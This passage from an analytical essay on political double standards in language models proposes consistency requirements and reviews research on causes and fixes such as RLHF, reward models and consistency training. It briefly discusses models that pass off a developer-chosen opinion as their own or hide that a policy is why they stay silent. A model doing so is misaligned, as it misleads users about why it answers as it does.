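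1. **The same likelihood ratio for the same evidence.** When a researcher reverses a study's result and keeps everything else relevant the same, the model applies the same ratio in the opposite direction. If it doesn't, it names a reason that would apply whichever side gained.
2. **Thresholds that vary only with stated stakes.** The developer publishes which errors count as serious and how much confidence each class of claim requires. Controversy alone never moves a claim into a stricter class.
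3. **Hedges that track uncertainty.** Two claims with the same probability get equally strong hedges, and each hedge identifies what is uncertain.
4. **One rule for judging sources.** The model considers a source's record, its access to the facts and its interests, and asks the same questions about sources on every side.
5. **Disclosure of other reasons for silence.** If a model withholds an answer because of a policy, an instruction or a concern about its influence, it tells the user that the evidence is not the reason.

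A model's figures can vary from one run to the next, so the developer would also have to publish a tolerance. It could set one using reversed studies on neutral subjects. If the ratios for those typically differ by 10 per cent, a difference of 10 per cent on a political subject would not indicate a double standard, but a consistent difference of 50 per cent would.

Model developers already accept part of the fifth requirement in less sensitive cases. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to use only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles. OpenAI considers it misleading to give kilometres without mentioning that miles are unavailable. Users are less likely to notice that a developer chose the model's opinion than that the units are wrong. Yet when a developer tells a model to oppose affirmative action, OpenAI allows the model to argue that position as its own,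 and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

### A factual question

Suppose a model gives a probability of 40 per cent to the claim that laws requiring photo identification at polling stations reduce turnout by at least one percentage point. It then reads two equally informative studies, both comparing neighbouring counties in different states. One supports the claim with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the other counts against it with a ratio of 3. The model's probability should remain at 40 per cent. If it gives the second study a ratio of only 1.5, it ends at 57 per cent and breaks the first requirement.

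Suppose also that the developer requires 70 per cent confidence before a model asserts an ordinary research finding, and 95 per cent before it tells people which documents they need to vote. The laws' effect on turnout and the document requirements are both politically contested, but a mistake about documents could stop someone from voting. If the model is 40 per cent confident that the laws reduce turnout by a point, it should assert neither that they do nor that they don't. It should apply the same 70 per cent threshold to a claim that text reminders reduce missed dental appointments.

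To hedge usefully, the model would explain that neighbouring counties may differ in how hard the parties campaigned. Merely calling voter identification divisive would not meet the third requirement. If the model asks a civil liberties group that opposes the laws for the data behind its estimate, it must ask the same of a conservative group that supports them. If the company running the service has banned discussion of election law, the model should tell the user that it has been instructed not to answer. It can do this without revealing the rest of its instructions.

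### A moral question

For the question of whether it is wrong for a doctor to help a terminally ill patient die, the first requirement becomes treating like arguments alike, because likelihood ratios don't apply. Opponents of assisted dying often argue that a law for a few patients will gradually extend to many. Opponents of gun registration argue that a register will lead to confiscation. If the model calls the first argument a prudent warning and the second a slippery-slope fallacy, it should be able to point to a difference in the evidence. Both arguments contain a prediction that the model can compare with what happened in places that tried the policy.

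The stakes are high whichever answer is wrong, so they alone can't explain why a model would condemn one practice and decline to judge another. A developer who wants a model to withhold judgment on assisted dying needs a separate reason, such as the model's influence over people who disagree, and should apply that reason to equally hard moral questions that aren't politically contested. When the model hedges, it should say what people disagree about, such as whether relieving suffering can outweigh the duty not to kill.

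A consistent standard would give a source special weight only on the parts of a question its expertise covers. In the debate over assisted dying, doctors are well placed to judge how long a patient is likely to live and whether drugs can control the pain. That expertise gives a medical association no special authority on whether killing is ever permissible. A model that deferred to the association on that moral question would need a reason for not deferring to a church.

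If the model then declines to give a view, it should tell the user that it is following a policy on contested moral questions. OpenAI accepts "I don't have any opinions on that" as an answer about affirmative action. The same reply about assisted dying would fail the fifth requirement, because the user couldn't tell whether the model had found the arguments evenly matched or wasn't allowed to choose between them.

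## Finding the cause and correcting it

A developer whose model breaks one of these requirements has to find out which stage of training or use caused the fault before choosing a repair.

### Comparing versions of one model

The most direct way to find the cause is to run the same test on two versions of a model that differ in one training stage. For post-training, the two versions are the finished model and its base model, which has not been post-trained.

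| Versions compared | What a change in the double standard shows | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and post-trained model | Post-training created, enlarged or reduced it | Which training examples were responsible |
| Without and with the system prompt | The standing instructions affect it | Whether the provider adds other, hidden instructions |
| Without and with web search | Searching affects it | Whether the search engine or the model's choice of pages is responsible |

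Suppose a model hedges the right's claims 2 percentage points more often than the left's before post-training, and 12 points more often afterwards. Adding the system prompt cuts the gap to 5 points, and then turning on web search raises it to 11. Post-training widened the gap by 10 points and search widened it by 6. Search might have a different effect without the system prompt, so the researcher should test that combination too.

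Base models are hard to test because many of them don't follow instructions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that the base version of OLMo, an open model, answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. If "no" had usually been the conservative answer, OLMo would have looked conservative.

In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) guarded against such errors. They gave fact-checked claims to base and post-trained versions of six models, and varied details about the person who had posted each claim, such as their job. They first checked that each model could tell true claims from false ones and that it doubted people who had posted falsehoods before. They also measured how much training changed the models' reactions to irrelevant details, such as the person's star sign, and counted an effect of the job only if it was larger than that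 change.

Post-training made models more suspicious of people in lower-status jobs only when it used an open training recipe called Tülu 3. Meta's own post-training of the same Llama base model had no such effect, so the cause was the recipe rather than the base model or post-training in general. The effect was below one percentage point. In OLMo 2, the effect appeared at the stage where the model learns from example conversations, but a search of all 866,138 of these conversations found no single source for it.

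Labels such as "Proud Republican" and "Proud Democrat" produced a different pattern, in which the direction of the shift from post-training followed the base model instead of the recipe. On politically neutral claims, post-training shifted both Llama-based models towards doubting the Republican more, by roughly 0.8 and 2.5 percentage points on claims they were unsure about, and shifted OLMo 2 about 1 point the other way. AlDahoul and Zaki treat this as a secondary result, but it suggests that two double standards in one model can have different causes.

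*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared models on more than 6,000 claims checked by PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. Web search improved accuracy moderately, but the sources the models cited leaned strongly liberal. A researcher could test whether those sources made the verdicts uneven by comparing errors on Democrats' and Republicans' claims with search on and off. Search can be switched on and off within the same Google model, but OpenAI's search versions were separate models, so they may have differed in other ways too.

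### Training text and human ratings

The simplest proposed cause is that models learn from text that leans left. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples from six open training datasets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six, by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.6 in the pre-training datasets and 4.5 to 6.3 in the post-training datasets. Most documents were not political. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated with the models' positions at 0.88 on average.

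That correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it looks, because the main training datasets resemble one another even more closely, with an average correlation of 0.96 across the same issues. A model's positions would therefore match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causation. Researchers could test for it directly by training two copies of a small model on text that differed only in its political balance, then comparing how the copies weighed evidence as well as which policies they supported.

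Human ratings are another possible cause. Developers often use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. The main model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how a bias in people's choices becomes a bias in the reward, using the example of answers that agree with the user.

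The same mathematics would apply to hedging. Under the standard formula, which appears in Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, training changes the odds of a hedged answer as follows:

new odds = old odds × (odds that raters prefer the hedged answer)^β

Here β measures how strongly training follows the reward. If raters prefer the hedged answer 60 per cent of the time, the preference odds are 1.5. With a β of 5, training multiplies the odds of hedging by about 7.6, so a model that hedged half the time before training would hedge 88 per cent of the time afterwards. The model would treat topics differently if raters had this preference only on political questions, and would treat political sides differently if they had it only for claims from the right.

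The formula doesn't show that raters have either preference. But post-training does seem to make models more reserved. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, the share of neutral answers to political material rose from 3.1 to 22.1 per cent for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 for Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2 for Qwen. Those results include no neutral topics for comparison, and the increase could come from deliberate training for neutrality or from raters' preferences.

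### Reward models trained on truth

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) suggests that training for truth might itself push models to the left. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using three sizes of the base model Pythia and four datasets, which covered science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday facts. They then used these models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one statement from the left and one from the right. The left's statements received higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size.

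Fulay and colleagues removed the little political content they found in the datasets, so that content can't explain the result. They also trained a simple program that learned only short word sequences, to see whether wording alone could produce the lean. The program showed the lean on the everyday facts but not clearly on the other three datasets, and they did not determine the cause.

Later research points to the base model as a cause. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based reward models tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. The base models already showed the same difference. More preference data narrowed the gap, but it took roughly 100,000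 comparisons to largely remove it.

Pythia's lean may likewise come from pretraining. Ceron and colleagues found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. But nobody has confirmed this explanation, and Christian and colleagues did not study Pythia or measure left–right lean. Researchers could test it by training several base models on the same true and false statements. They would also need better political statements, because an older OpenAI model wrote the original pairs and nobody matched the two sides for strength of evidence.

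### Developers' choices

Developers' rules could directly cause a double standard, as the earlier example of treating unintentional discrimination as dogma shows. However, the available evidence concerns models' political leanings rather than their evidential standards. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 19 models wrote about 3,991 political figures and then rated how favourable their own descriptions were. Western models favoured figures associated with human rights and inclusion, while Chinese models favoured those associated with state stability.

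Differences in training text could explain a gap between models from different countries, but they explain less of the gap between models from the same country. Among American models, Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures, while xAI's Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism. But the two companies may have used different text, raters and rules, and the study can't show which of these caused the difference. A researcher could run one Grok model under successive versions of its published system prompt and measure what each new rule changed.

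### Must an aligned model lean left?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a lean to the left is a consequence of good training and not a fault. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Developers align models, meaning that they train them to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. Harmlessness involves avoiding harm, exclusion and discrimination, which are central concerns of the left. Developers don't train models to honour loyalty, authority or sanctity, which conservatives value more.
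3. Honesty involves following the best evidence and expert consensus, which far-right claims about climate and vaccines often contradict.
4. The lean enters during post-training, when developers pursue these aims, and not simply from the training text.
5. A harmless and honest model must therefore lean left, and researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against alignment.

The second step, from avoiding harm to left-wing views, is too quick. Opponents of abortion also appeal to harm, as do people who say that gun control leaves victims defenceless. A rule against harm doesn't settle these disputes until someone decides whose interests count and which predictions to believe. And if models lean left partly because developers leave out loyalty and authority, that is a choice developers could make differently.

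The third step is right that honesty can favour one side on a particular question, but honesty can also count against groups on the left, as it does on genetically modified foods. Hagendorff cites the truth-trained reward models as support, suggesting that their left lean reflected the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate. But scientific consensus can't explain why their lean was more than three times as large on labour unions as on climate change, or why it reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

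Evidence for the fourth step is mixed. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) also summarises research in which base models were fairly neutral and post-trained ones leaned further left. But Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 leaned in the same direction as its later versions, only more weakly. Base models often answer inconsistently, which can pull their average towards the centre and make them look neutral. Post-training may therefore strengthen or reveal a lean that was already there.

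Grok 4.3 is also a possible counterexample to the word "must." *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* places models on a scale of US policy preferences, where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Mitt Romney +9.5. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 −5.0, but Grok 4.3 scored +3.0. A defender of the argument could reply that Grok is poorly aligned, but if leaning right is taken as the proof of poor alignment, no model could count against the argument.

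Hagendorff is right that a score in the exact centre is a poor target when the evidence favours one side. But even if all the premises were true, they would only justify a model reaching conclusions that lean one way. They wouldn't justify it holding the two sides to different standards of evidence.

### Changing the prompt or the sources

Adding instructions is the easiest remedy. In conversations on its website, Anthropic includes a public system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, but it does not add this prompt to requests that programmers send directly. *Reducing Political Manipulation* tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without this prompt on the Center for AI Safety's benchmark.

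| Claude Opus 4.7 | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system prompt | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| With the system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

The prompt made paired answers more alike in framing but less helpful, mostly by turning fully helpful answers into partly helpful ones. The model may have become more balanced by committing to less, which would be a poor trade-off. The change could also be an improvement, since the benchmark penalises substantial hedges even when the evidence warrants them. The two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

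Simple instructions to be unbiased have often failed, as they did with political personas and with citations. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, instead searched for a better prompt automatically. Their models labelled news articles as left, centre or right, with and without an outlet's name. Post-trained versions reacted to the names more than base versions did. The correction worked as follows:

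1. The model labels ten centrist articles under different outlet names.
2. A program scores how far the names shift the labels and how often the shifts match the outlets' politics, then combines the two scores. Lower is better.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the earlier prompts and their scores and writes a new prompt.
4. The process repeats until the combined score falls below 0.3 or ten rounds have passed.

The final prompt gave the model an impartial role and made it assess the article's content step by step before choosing a label. On the full set of articles, this prompt lowered the combined score from 0.529 to 0.279 for Qwen 2.5 and from 0.510 to 0.362 for Gemma 2.

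| Model | Size of shifts, before and after | Match with outlets' politics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.439 → 0.385 | 0.605 → 0.088 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.479 → 0.178 | 0.540 → 0.480 |

Park and Kim conclude that Qwen became insensitive to outlet names, but its shifts shrank by only 12 per cent. The names still changed its answers, though no longer in line with the outlets' politics. A model that ignored names would score 0.33 for the match between its shifts and the outlets' politics, because an unchanged label counts as a match when the outlet is centrist. Qwen scored well below that. Gemma's result is better evidence of a correction, because its shifts became much smaller. Neither result shows that a model would judge an article's reliability more fairly, since the task was to label the article's politics.

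Developers can also give models better evidence. When DeVerna and colleagues gave models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, an accuracy score rose from below 0.3 to as high as 0.90, on a scale of 0 to 1. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could do well by copying it. Supplying evidence also replaces the model's evidential standard with that of whoever selects the sources, which helps only if they apply it evenly.

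### Political Consistency Training

Retraining takes more effort but can change a model's default behaviour. The Center for AI Safety developed Political Consistency Training, which rewards a model for being both balanced and helpful. The Center applied it to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model:

1. A language model selects about 500 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, using the rule described earlier.
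2. For one half of the training, it writes requests to be told how good or bad a position, policy or person from each side is. A helpfulness judge scores each answer from 0 to 5, and refusals and heavy hedges lose points.
3. For the other half, the request is simply "Tell me about" the topic. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes two anchor answers in advance, one with a subtle slant to the left and one with a subtle slant to the right.
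4. A sentiment judge places the model's answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), using the anchors as a guide. A score of 3 means midway between them. The judge also scores how helpful the answer is.
5. The program multiplies the rewards for balance and helpfulness, and the model learns to give answers that earn more.

Multiplying the two rewards stops the model from earning points by being balanced but useless.

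| Answer in the sentiment half | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway and substantial | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and substantial | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Midway but sitting on the fence | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and substantial | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Midway but useless | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The training raised Qwen3-14B's Sentiment Consistency from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6 to 95.1, higher than any of the leading models in the comparison. Gemini judged the answers during training and GPT-5.5 judged the final test, so the gains did not simply come from training the model to score well with the final judge. With three other judges, Sentiment Consistency after training ranged from 45.2 to 59.8 per cent, well above the original model's scores. The model's score on Anthropic's even-handedness test rose from 82 to 98 per cent.

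Some of the gain may reflect practice, because both the training and the Center's benchmark include requests to say how good or bad something is. Practice can't explain all of it, since the model also improved on types of request it hadn't trained on. On requests for evidence, its Sentiment Consistency rose from 17.8 to 52.2 per cent. Of the five types of request, this is the most relevant to evidential standards, and the model still scored lowest on it.

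### Does the midpoint follow the evidence?

The sentiment judge rewards an answer for its position between two anchors, not for its agreement with the evidence. Suppose good research shows that a claim is 90 per cent likely to be true, but the left anchor puts the figure at 95 per cent and the right anchor at 35 per cent. The midpoint is 65 per cent, so training could reward the model for understating a well-supported claim. A more extreme right anchor would lower the midpoint further, even with the same evidence.

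When the Center audited the anchors, it checked whether each had the requested slant and whether the two were easy to tell apart, but not whether they were equally far from the evidence. *Reducing Political Manipulation* acknowledges that the midpoint on a policy issue need not be the consensus position, and suggests that developers could aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly instead. That might suit policy questions, but a citizens' assembly can also be wrong about the facts. The paper's three further evaluations cover even-handedness, policy preferences and how the model values different people's lives, so none of them tests the paper's claim to preserve consensus positions.

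The problem is smaller if the anchors state the same facts and differ only in emphasis and wording. In that case, the training may improve the tone of the answers without changing how the model weighs evidence. A researcher could test this by giving the model invented studies before and after training and asking for a probability, which has no tone.

Suppose each study should get a likelihood ratio of 4, the claim has a prior probability of 50 per cent, and the untrained model gives studies that favour the right a ratio of only 1.5. The table shows the probability the model would give to a claim that favours the left, before training and after each of three possible training outcomes.

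| Independent studies supplied | Before training | Weighs evidence evenly | Always gives the midpoint | Changes only its tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each side | 73% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| Two for the left | 94% | 94% | 50% | 94% |
| Two for the right | 31% | 6% | 50% | 31% |

When the evidence is balanced, a model that weighs it evenly and a model that always gives the midpoint will both answer 50 per cent, so the researcher needs the cases with unequal evidence to distinguish them. The researcher should also include the same cases on neutral subjects, to check that training hasn't changed how the model weighs evidence in general, and should measure drift with irrelevant details, as AlDahoul and Zaki did.

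A developer could also use such studies for training, rewarding the model when its probability moves as far as the evidence justifies. The final test would then need new topics and study designs, so that the model couldn't pass by remembering the answers.
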